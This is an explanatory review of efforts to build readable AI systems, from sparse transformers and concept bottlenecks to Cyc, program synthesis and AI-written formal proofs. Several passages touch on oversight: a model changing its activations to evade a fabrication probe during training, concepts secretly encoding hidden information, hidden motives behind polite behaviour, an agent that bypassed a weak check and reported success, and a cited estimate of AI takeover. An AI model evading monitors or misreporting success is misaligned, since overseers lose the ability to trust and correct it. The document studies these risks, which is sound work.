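A neuron with only a few connections cannot spread a concept across hundreds of numbers. To test whether this makes the network easier to read, the OpenAI researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing some code. They then gave every neuron and other small part of the model an on/off switch. Switching a part off fixes it at its average activation, so it carries no information about the input. A second round of training adjusts only the switches, leaving on as few parts as possible while keeping the error on the task below a set limit. This method does not always find the smallest circuit, and the researchers removed some leftover parts by hand.

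One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 parts and nine connections, and works as follows:

1. In the first layer, one neuron activates on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the quoted text, part of a later attention layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's value from there.
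3. A positive value raises the score for a double closing mark, and a negative value raises the score for a single one.

Unlike the Dallas graph, this account includes the reason the model attends to a particular token. When the researchers fixed everything outside a task's circuit at its average value, the model still did the task almost perfectly. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance.

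Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and uses a high average as a sign of a list within a list. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The sparse model did fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability failed on them too, so the researchers had found a flaw in ordinary models by reading a sparse one.

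They also applied the same switches to a dense model that predicted code about equally well. Its circuits were roughly 16 times larger on average. Gradient descent trained both models, so the difference supports a limited version of the training-method explanation, that ordinary training builds more tangled structure than a task requires.

### One weight at a time

Twenty hand-picked tasks cover little of what even a small model does, and each of the three circuits that Gao and colleagues interpreted closely took a researcher about a day. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim instead tested single feed-forward weights across ordinary text. They set a weight to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had an AI model write a short rule describing those places. They then restored the weight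 only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this repaired at least 75% of the damage, restoring the weight everywhere else instead repaired at most 25%, and the rule covered no more than half of the text.

On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models reliably passed, against 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small dense model. In a closer comparison, between two models with the same architecture that were both trained on simple stories, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparse training therefore makes individual weights several times more likely to have a simple description, but most of the remaining nonzero weights still lack one. Even a passing rule describes only when a weight matters, without describing what it does.

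### The price of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an equally capable dense model, both to train and to run.

Sparse models are inefficient partly because of the chips they run on. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second when multiplying dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in the general-purpose circuits that can skip scattered zeros. Better training methods and software could recover some of the lost efficiency. But Gao and colleagues think sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, because even a purpose-built chip would need extra space for wiring to send any weight anywhere.

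At a fixed size, a sparser model is easier to read but worse at predicting code. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both readability and prediction. This suggests, as did the example of the pentagon of overlapping features, that readability depends partly on how much room a model has. However, the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists this as an unsolved problem.

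### Letting only a few neurons activate

Developers can also leave the weights dense and limit how many neurons are active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the strongest activations pass on a signal for each token.

An AI model then described 100 of the neurons and used its descriptions to tell which texts activated them. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons from a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. Small groups of neurons were also enough to explain particular predictions. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons reproduced 95% of the probability the model gave to "eat". When the researchers pushed a hunger neuron strongly in the wrong direction, "eat" became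 much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model to reach the same loss. To estimate the trade-off more generally, Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models of different widths and fitted this formula, where M measures the width of the layers and K is the number of active neurons:

loss ≈ 1.7 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

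Cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers about 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase. This takes far fewer resources than making the weights sparse, but all 35 models were tiny and trained on very simple text.

The researchers also trained a small dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron mixed together about 150 of the sparse ones. The two layers do nearly the same job, so the mixing must come from fitting the job into fewer neurons, not from the job itself. Sparse models may have a smaller advantage over dense ones at large scale, since Cammarata, Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in much larger ordinary models already have one main function.

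### Rudin's argument

Researchers who work with simpler kinds of data have long argued that people give up on readable models too early. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that people should design interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of building opaque ones and explaining them afterwards.

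One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A short list of rules is about as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Anyone can check how the rules apply to a particular defendant.

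Rudin's explanation for such cases is that a set of data often allows a great many models that are about equally accurate. The more there are, the more likely it is that at least one is readable. Suppose one accurate model in 1,000 is readable. Among 10 accurate models chosen at random, the chance of finding a readable one is about 1%, but among 10,000 it is:

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

Language models also have many equally good alternatives, since retraining one from different starting weights produces different final weights with about the same loss. But the argument depends on what share of these alternatives is readable, and there are reasons to expect a much smaller share for language than for tables. The columns of a table already have names, such as age and number of offences, so a model can combine a few meaningful quantities, whereas a single token means little without its context.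 Whether someone is arrested again also depends on many things the table does not record, so extra complexity soon stops improving the predictions. In language, almost every additional fact or pattern helps a model predict some text, and a short list of rules would leave out nearly all of them.

The sparse transformers partly support Rudin's argument, because they are easier to read than dense models with the same loss. But they are also much larger or need much more compute, whereas the rules that match COMPAS are simpler and cheaper than the tool they could replace.

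A related article, *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), says that most people who use machine learning do not even try to build an interpretable model. For years, most people who built language models did not try either, so the fact that no readable language model matches the best opaque ones is only weak evidence that none can.

### Routing predictions through named concepts

Before it gives an answer, a network with a concept bottleneck must express its input in terms that people have chosen. To identify a bird, for example, the network might first estimate how strongly the picture shows a red wing, a hooked beak and a long tail, and then calculate the species from those estimates alone. The training data must include labels for the concepts as well as the species.

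Guide Labs, an AI company, has applied this idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters, which it announced in February 2026 (Guide Labs, *Steerling-8B*, 2026). *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built it. The company first created labels by extracting more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and training another model to mark where each concept occurs in over a trillion tokens of text. The concepts include topics, such as methods of genetic alteration, and tones, such as "analytical".

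Steerling fills in blanked-out tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always writing from left to right. Its transformer layers are otherwise fairly ordinary, but just before the final multiplication a concept module splits their output into three parts:

score of a token = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The roughly 100,000 unnamed concepts are directions that the model learns without labels. The remainder holds whatever the concepts miss. Because the model adds these parts together, anyone can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to a token's score. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts can contribute at once.

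Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the model's predictions and the remainder for about 12%. According to Guide Labs, removing the remainder has only a small effect on several benchmarks. But the 87.6% includes unnamed concepts. For example, if named concepts contributed 5 points to a token's score, unnamed concepts 2 and the remainder 1, concepts would account for 87.5% of the score, but named concepts for only 62.5%.

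Even a concept's name may not reveal what it contributes. The concepts do affect the output, since the scores are sums of their contributions. This answers an objection in a forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, that training a model to match labels could make it look interpretable although the labelled concepts have no real effect on its decisions. The more serious worry is that the concepts carry information their names do not mention. There are about 2^360 ways to choose 32 concepts from 33,000, so the choice can encode about 360 bits, while identifying one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 takes only about 17. A model could therefore use an odd combination of topics and tones to pick out a particular number or surname. Training penalises concept strengths that disagree with the labels, which makes such a code harder to develop but does not rule it out.

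The concept module also holds only about 4% of the parameters. The other 96% are in transformer layers that compute which concepts are present, and these layers are no easier to read than usual. If Steerling recommends the wrong medicine, a doctor could see that a concept for kidney disease raised the score of the drug's name, but not why the model activated that concept.

Steerling averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, range from 48.2% to 67.3%. Steerling does worst in mathematics, scoring 8% on one test where the best of the six scores 31.4%. Since Steerling had less training, these figures do not show how much of the gap is due to the concepts. Madsen and colleagues tested this more directly by training smaller models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The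 module reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. The larger models also identified the concepts more accurately and relied on them more.

### Choosing what a model learns from its data

Goodfire plans to use interpretability to guide what a network learns from each training example, without changing the network's architecture. The company calls this intentional design.

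Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a text that solves mathematics problems in the style of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at mathematics and also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to split an update into its effects on different features. In a much simplified case, the result might be:

update = 3 × mathematics direction + 4 × pirate direction

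Deleting the second part would not leave a developer with only the mathematics, because the data still reward pirate talk and later updates create another way to produce it. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this problem by not working against gradient descent.

If training penalises a model whenever a probe detects that it is making something up, the model may change its activations to evade the probe instead of making up less, as *AGI Ruin* warned about such detectors. Developers could then no longer rely on the probe to detect fabrication.

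Goodfire addresses this by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the text generated by the model being trained, and the probe examines the copy's activations. Training can change those activations only by changing the text, which removes the easiest way to evade the probe. In Goodfire's experiments, this method reduced invented statements and remained effective over billions of tokens of training. The probe even continued to work on the trained model itself.

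This is good evidence about false statements, which are visible in the text that the frozen copy processes, but it applies less well to hidden motives. If a model learned to behave politely for a new and worrying reason, the copy might process the polite text and show nothing unusual.

Amodei hopes to use interpretability as an independent check on finished models, which becomes harder if developers have already used it in training. Goodfire suggests guiding training with tools that need little compute and keeping a separate set of slower, more thorough tools for the final test. The company admits that the two sets might share a weakness, because its most successful tools all rely on similar assumptions about how networks represent features. A model that learned to evade one tool might therefore evade the others too.

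### What readability costs at scale

| Approach | Largest demonstration | What becomes easier to read | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights (Gao and colleagues) | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Whole circuits for simple tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power |
| Few active neurons (Korznikov and colleagues) | Five layers, children's stories | Neurons and small circuits | Eight times as many neurons per layer |
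| Named concepts (Madsen and colleagues) | 8 billion parameters | The last step before each token | Labels for a trillion tokens, and a small loss of performance |
| Intentional design (Goodfire) | Further training of existing language models | The effects of each training example | Interpretability tools that run throughout training |

The approaches that make the largest share of a network readable have so far worked only in the smallest models. Kimi K3 has 350 times as many parameters as Steerling, and its parameters outnumber the sparse transformers' nonzero weights by tens of thousands to one. Developers can therefore choose how tangled the circuits are in small models, but in large ones they have made only the final step readable. Nobody knows whether going further would get easier with better methods or harder as the models learned more complicated things. Gao and colleagues accept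 that capable models may do some tasks in ways that have no simple description.

Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to train a leading model with sparse weights, and propose using sparse models to study dense ones. They first trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translator between their activations at each layer. They then changed the value that represents the type of quotation mark in the sparse model, translated the change and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single mark. This worked less well on a second task. To limit the computation needed, they suggest training the sparse partner of a large model only on a narrow and important kind of behaviour, such as deception.

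## Learning systems that do not rest on gradient-trained matrices

Methods that use sparse weights, named concepts or guided updates still train models by gradient descent. The case against the training method depends on the stronger claim that another method could build equally capable systems from parts whose meaning people already know. Some candidate methods are older than deep learning.

### Writing the knowledge down

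Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984, is the largest attempt to hand-code common sense into a machine. Its staff wrote everyday knowledge as sentences in formal logic. Lenat (1995) gives the examples that nobody eats while asleep and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, though half a table isn't a table. Reference books rarely mention such things because every reader already knows them.

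Programs called reasoners combine the sentences to draw conclusions. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc spotted possible insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier. Cyc had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other, so it concluded that these two did. No tool for reading neural networks explains a conclusion as briefly and exactly. An investigator who doubts Cyc's conclusion can find the rule and check whether the two were ever in the office on the same days.

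Liu writes in *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, that Cyc had 30 million rules after 40 years, $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. That is less than $7 a rule, and about 60 rules per person per working day. Lenat had predicted that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn by reading texts and running its own experiments. According to *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), which quotes Liu's essay, this never happened. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence, and adds that the company's secrecy has made matters worse.

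Even at 1,000 bits per rule, Cyc's 30 million rules would fit into less than 4 GB, while the lowest estimate for a trillion-parameter model is 125 GB. The rules are general, so each can lead to many conclusions, but the gap is still consistent with Byrnes's argument against writing everything in by hand.

A rule-based system becomes unreadable as a whole as it grows, even though a person can still read each rule. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) notes that Cyc needs a large number of reasoners to produce useful knowledge. To predict an answer, a person would have to know which reasoners will find which rules.

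Language models could now write such rules much faster than Lenat's staff did, but a person checking one rule a minute would still need 250 working years to get through 30 million. Cyc's failure is therefore stronger evidence against entering knowledge by hand than against storing it as sentences.

### Learning programs from examples

A computer can also learn programs, by searching for one that fits a set of examples. In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum did this for handwritten letters from 50 alphabets. Their system stores each letter as a probabilistic program, meaning one that makes some of its choices at random. The program chooses a number of pen strokes, the shape of each stroke and the place where it joins the others, and then adds a little wobble. Given a picture of an unfamiliar letter, the system looks for the program most likely to have drawn it:

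probability of a program given the picture ∝ (probability of the program) × (probability that it draws this picture)

Suppose a one-stroke program has a prior probability of 0.02 and a 10% chance of drawing something like the picture, while a two-stroke program has a prior of 0.01 and a 40% chance. Multiplying each prior by the matching chance gives 0.002 and 0.004, so the two-stroke program is twice as likely to have produced the picture. The system learned its priors from recordings of people writing in 30 of the alphabets. In a test, it saw a new letter once and then had to pick out another example of that letter from 20 candidates. It got this wrong 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people and 8% for the best neural network tested.

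Lake and colleagues told their system in advance that letters consist of strokes. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, builds up more of its own vocabulary. It starts with a few basic functions and repeats three steps:

1. It searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, while a neural network suggests which functions to try first.
2. It looks for pieces of code that recur in the solutions and adds the most useful ones to its library as new functions.
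3. It trains the neural network on the solved tasks and on new tasks made by running random programs.

One of the programs it learned sorts a list of numbers. In plainer notation, it is:

sort(list) = the nth largest number in the list, for n = 1, 2, 3, and so on to the end

For the numbers 3, 9 and 5, this gives 9, 5, 3. DreamCoder had built its function for the nth largest number from a function for the maximum, which it had built from a function that keeps only the items meeting a condition. Ellis and colleagues estimated that a brute-force search for the same program, using only the basic functions, would take more than 10^72 years.

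DreamCoder trains its neural network by gradient descent, so the network is as opaque as any other trained that way. But the network affects only how soon the search finds a program. The finished program runs without the network, and anyone can test the program on new lists.

As the library grows, a reader has to follow one function into another, as in any large piece of software. The functions DreamCoder creates also have numbers instead of names. To address this, Gabriel Grand and colleagues in 2024 had a language model give each new function a name and a description. This helps if the name is accurate, but a misleading name could do more harm than a number.

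The main limit is the search for programs. DreamCoder's tasks involved short lists, text editing, simple drawings and block towers, each with a clear test of success. A program that predicts ordinary text as well as a language model would be far longer, and nobody has found one by such a search.

### Machines more like brains

A spiking neuron sends out brief, identical pulses, much as a biological neuron does, whereas a neuron in an ordinary network outputs a number. The spiking neuron keeps a running total that rises with each incoming pulse and leaks away in between, and it fires when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, each pulse adds 0.6, and the total halves every millisecond. If two pulses arrive together, they bring the total to 1.2 and the neuron fires. If they arrive a millisecond apart, the first has faded to 0.3 by the time the second arrives, so the total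 reaches only 0.9 and the neuron doesn't fire. The same number of pulses through the same connections can therefore produce different results depending on their timing.

A common learning rule for spiking networks strengthens a connection if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens it if the order is reversed. This rule replaces gradient descent, although many researchers train spiking networks with a version of gradient descent. With either method, the network stores what it learns in connection strengths that nobody has assigned a meaning to.

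*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* ranks brain-like machines as harder to read than ordinary networks because of their timing and because their connection strengths are difficult to read. The second problem applies mainly to analog devices. Intel's Hala Point, a 2024 machine with 1.15 billion spiking neurons, is digital, so engineers can in principle copy its state and rerun it, though the timing problem remains.

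1a3orn also doubts that any quite different design will work, because every intelligent animal has a brain made of a great many simple connected units, and because neural networks took only a few years to overtake the vision, speech and translation programs that engineers had spent decades writing. 1a3orn does not call this proof. The evidence from animals is weaker than the evidence from engineering, since even distantly related animals inherited nerve cells from a common ancestor, and alternatives may never have arisen.

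### Designs that keep gradient descent

Several proposed alternatives to today's AI change the architecture or the objective but still train most of the system by gradient descent. Neurosymbolic hybrids, for example, join a neural network to written rules. In DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, a network can read handwritten digits while a short logic program adds them up. Suppose the network gives the first picture a 90% chance of being a 1 and a 10% chance of being a 7, and the second an 80% chance of being a 2 and a 20% chance of being a 3. The program then gives the sum 3 a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. The training examples are labelled only with the correct sums, and gradient descent adjusts the network until the program gives those sums high probabilities.

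The addition step is readable, but the digits the network outputs may not match the digits it was shown. If every training pair is a 2 with a 4 or a 2 with a 3, the correct sums are 6 and 5. A network that reads every 2 as a 1, every 3 as a 4 and every 4 as a 5 also gets 1 + 5 = 6 and 1 + 4 = 5. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. More varied pairs or a few labelled digits would fix it in this example. Wentworth noted the same problem with the labels in causal graphs.

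Hybrids work best where the rules are complete. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems in 2024. A language model suggested points or lines to add to the diagram, and a symbolic program derived the consequences. A student can follow the proof but can't see why the model suggested a particular point. Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus hoped for a much broader hybrid, arguing in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) that language models would have to be paired with a system like Cyc before people could trust them.

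Yann LeCun, who doubts that language models will reach general intelligence, proposed another design in 2022. Its world model does not predict every pixel of a video or every word of a text. One network, the encoder, turns what it sees into a summary, a list of numbers, and a second network predicts the summary of the part it cannot see:

loss = distance between predictor(encoder(visible part)) and encoder(hidden part)

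Further precautions stop the encoder from producing the same summary for every input, which would make the loss zero. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), a model of this kind with about a billion parameters, learned from more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan a robot arm's movements.

LeCun's full design also has a separate module that scores how good or bad an outcome is, and engineers would hard-code part of this module. This revives the older hope of reading a system's goals without reading its beliefs. But gradient descent trains both the encoder and the predictor, and nobody decides what the numbers in a summary represent, so the source of opacity remains. Reading a summary may be harder than reading a language model's activations, because the logit lens and the Jacobian lens both rely on the final multiplication that a language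 model uses to produce words, and a model that outputs only summaries has no such step.

### Proving an opaque system safe

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues suggested in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that people might not need to interpret an AI's internals. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in any situation the world model allows.

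Suppose a neural network controls the valve on a 100-litre water tank. The world model is:

level after a minute = level now + inflow − outflow

Suppose a network controls the outlet valve of a tank, and the specification is that the tank never overflows. At most 5 litres flow in each minute, and 8 flow out if the valve is open. The verifier only has to show that the valve is open whenever the level is above 90 litres. From 90 litres or less, the level can reach at most 95 in one minute. From anywhere between 90 and 95, it falls by at least 3 because the valve is open. A tank that starts at or below 95 litres therefore never exceeds 95, however the network makes its decisions. If nobody can prove that the network opens the valve in time, an engineer can add a line of code that opens it above 90 litres whatever the network does.

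People have to be able to read the specification, because no proof can establish that it expresses what they want. They also have to understand the world model well enough to notice what it leaves out, such as a blocked drain. Dalrymple and colleagues allow weaker versions in which the world model is a trained black box, but then the model used to judge the AI is opaque. The AI can be opaque, and so can the verifier if a small, trustworthy program checks its proofs.

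Existing proofs about neural networks cover small ones. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of experimental 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. An AI that gives medical advice or runs a company would need a world model that includes patients, customers and courts, so the model would grow for the same reason Cyc did. The AI's specification would also have to define harm. Guaranteed safety looks most achievable for narrow jobs with good mathematical models, such as running a power grid, and least achievable for a general assistant.

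### Opaque authors of readable programs

An opaque model can still produce readable output, such as a program. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) presents an agent that uses language models to improve programs. A user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores any version of the program. The language models propose changes, the evaluator scores the results, and the agent bases its next proposals on versions that scored well. This resembles breeding pictures in Picbreeder, except that an automatic score replaces the visitor's taste.

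One result helps to decide which machine in Google's data centres should run a new job. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing power that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's white paper gives the formula it found:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The machine with the highest score gets the job. If the job would take half of a machine's free processing power and half of its free memory, the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. If it would take 20% of the processing power and 80% of the memory, the score is −(0.2 + 0.8 + 4 + 0.25) = −5.25. The formula thus avoids placements that use up a machine's memory but leave processing power that no other job can use. Google DeepMind reported that the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. The company preferred it to a neural network partly because engineers could read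 and debug it.

Gradient-trained models produced this formula, which is the kind of system that critics of gradient training want. Engineers can check every case of the formula without knowing why a language model produced it. They cannot tell from the formula alone that it is the best choice, because that depends on the jobs that Google's customers run. The evaluator used simulation to determine that it was.

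AlphaEvolve is now a commercial product. Zhong Junbo (2026), in *谷歌 AlphaEvolve 正式上线*, reports that any Google Cloud customer can select a piece of code, set limits on properties like delay and memory, and get an improved version within hours. In November 2026 DeepMind combined teams of agents with formal proofs to speed up quantum algorithms for modelling chemistry and fusion, as Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) describe in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*. All these tasks have an automatic test of success. No evaluator can score whether a short program understands tax law, and even with such an evaluator, the best-scoring program would probably be long.

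### Proofs for 123 libraries

A proof can rule out rare failures that testing misses, because it covers every case. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which Claude wrote in a project with Theorem, a formal verification company. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data to a library to see whether it crashes. The project turned each test into a statement about all possible data. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs guarantee that for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Testing could not cover all these inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits.

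Claude wrote the proofs for a checker called Rocq. Rocq's core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of logic. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length in its title, and a person reading one line a second without a break would need more than five years to finish. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that a typical proof has 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs, because if the kernel and the statements being proved are right, it makes no difference whether Claude was careless, confused or trying to deceive people when it wrote them.

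The work also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. In a related experiment, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. It agreed with the standard interpreter on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs, and the differences were known special cases.

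These proofs weaken the analogy with computer security that some critics of gradient training use, because restricting how people write software is no longer the only practical way to be sure of it. The project took only a few weeks, even though most of the libraries' developers did not write their code with proof in mind. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof about a complete program for the processors in most PCs and servers.

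But the method does not carry over to the weights of a language model. Engineers could prove that the software running a model never crashes, but the proof would hold for any weights, including those of a model that lies. To prove that a model does not lie, they would first have to define lying as a property of its weights.

The guarantee for the libraries covers only 239 ways of calling them, in programs that do one thing at a time on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. According to OpenNET, it does not cover faults caused by several tasks running at once, by libraries that a program loads while running, or by malfunctioning hardware. A library that never crashes could also still give wrong answers or contain a backdoor that secretly sends data to a stranger.

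### The part people still have to read

Even when a machine can check the proof, people still have to make sure that the statement being proved captures what they want. For example, if a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

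Sometimes the statement being proved is very short. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a proof for which Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. The theorem itself, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, fits on one line.

Security needs a much longer definition. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved that code from the messaging app Signal protects its users' messages. Their agents' proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and rest on 26,000 lines of security definitions and processor rules, which people have to trust. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the work covers one-to-one messaging but not key generation. As a check, the team put two old bugs back into the program, and the agents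 proved that each one broke a security guarantee.

Errors in specifications are common. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a set of 161 problems that test whether AI can write verified programs, and found that 80 had arguably wrong specifications. The benchmark's makers had accepted all of these specifications. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI-written security software with proofs that missed real defects, such as an encoder that worked for only one of its settings. In another case, an agent bypassed a weak check and reported success.

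The software that a verified program runs on can also have bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes tests of a compression program that had been verified in Lean, a proof checker like Rocq. The tests revealed a memory error in the code that Lean programs need to run.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, suggests that people stop calling software "formally verified" and instead always name the properties proved and the assumptions made. Keles thinks this matters more now that AI has multiplied the number of proofs. When a few experts spent years on each proof, others could rely on their reputations and on peer review to rule out a trivial specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, likewise see specification and modelling as the new bottleneck because proofs are getting cheap. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic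 Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) puts the cost of AI-written proofs at a few dollars per line of program.

This arrangement secures the things a model makes, if people can state what they want from them. It does little for what the model does directly, such as advising a patient, negotiating by email or choosing which of two bugs to mention. There is no short statement to prove about those outputs, so developers still have to understand the model or trust it. None of the systems without gradient-trained networks comes close to a language model's range, so no working example supports the premise that a readable method could match language models.

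### The systems compared

| System | What it stores | How it learns | Readability as it grows | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Sentences in logic | People write them | Single rules stay clear, but their joint effects do not | 30 million rules and some commercial uses |
| DreamCoder | Programs and a library of functions | Search, with a neural network as guide | Good while the programs are short | Small tasks with lists, text and drawings |
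| Spiking networks | Connection strengths | Timing rules or gradient descent | Probably worse than ordinary networks | 1.15 billion neurons in one machine |
| Neurosymbolic hybrids | Weights and written rules | Gradient descent for the weights | The rules stay clear, but the network does not | Olympiad geometry |
| LeCun's world models | Weights | Gradient descent | No better than other networks | Planning for robot arms |
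| Guaranteed safe AI | A world model and a specification, alongside any AI | Any method | The world model grows with the task | Proofs about networks of 300 neurons |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs | Language models propose changes and an evaluator scores them | Depends on the length of the program | Use in Google's data centres, and a commercial product |
| Claude's library proofs | Proofs and repaired code | Claude writes and Rocq checks | Nobody can read the proofs, but people can read the statements | 239 entry points in 123 libraries |

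## Whether gradient training is enough for general intelligence

No AI system that people can interpret performs as well as gradient-trained models, so it matters a lot how far gradient training can go. People often confuse the question of whether gradient training can produce general intelligence with the question of whether developers should use it to do so while nobody can interpret the resulting models.

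LeCun and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagree about how capable current methods will become and how dangerous AI is. LeCun thinks language models will not reach human-level intelligence. He also told reporters in Seoul that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jets, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Christiano expects very rapid progress and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. He therefore wants a pause until alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and security are in much better shape, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

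### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for general learning methods is *The Bitter Lesson* by Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that methods able to use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. In chess, massive search beat attempts to encode an understanding of the game in 1997, and the same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Each time, the built-in knowledge helped at first, but then progress levelled off.

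Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. If the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, then after ten years a method that can use the extra computation has 32 times as much for the same money. A team writing rules by hand still adds them no faster than people can write.

Gradient descent uses computation very efficiently. Backpropagation finds all the slopes in a trillion-weight model with only a few times the computation needed to run the model once. Measuring the slopes by slightly changing one weight at a time would take a trillion runs. DreamCoder's search for programs has no equivalent shortcut, which is a large part of why it has been limited to small tasks.

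But the lesson does not favour gradient descent in particular. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. One of his examples of success is Deep Blue, which Yudkowsky and Soares use as their example of a program whose builders understood it. A method that learned readable programs and kept improving with more computation would fit the lesson just as well. Sutton also notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, a built-in structure that applies the same small detector everywhere in a picture.

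Sutton's second conclusion, which bears more directly on opacity, is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so developers should build in only the methods that can discover them. This is a stronger version of Byrnes's argument about the colour of tires. Like Cyc's failure, though, the history is evidence against writing the contents down by hand, not against building a machine that finds them and stores them in a readable form.

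### Unfamiliar problems

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, has argued for years that large models mostly apply memorised skills and do badly at unfamiliar problems. His main evidence, according to The Decoder, is that models grew enormously up to GPT-4.5 while their scores on the first ARC benchmark barely rose. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) stated that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization". Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

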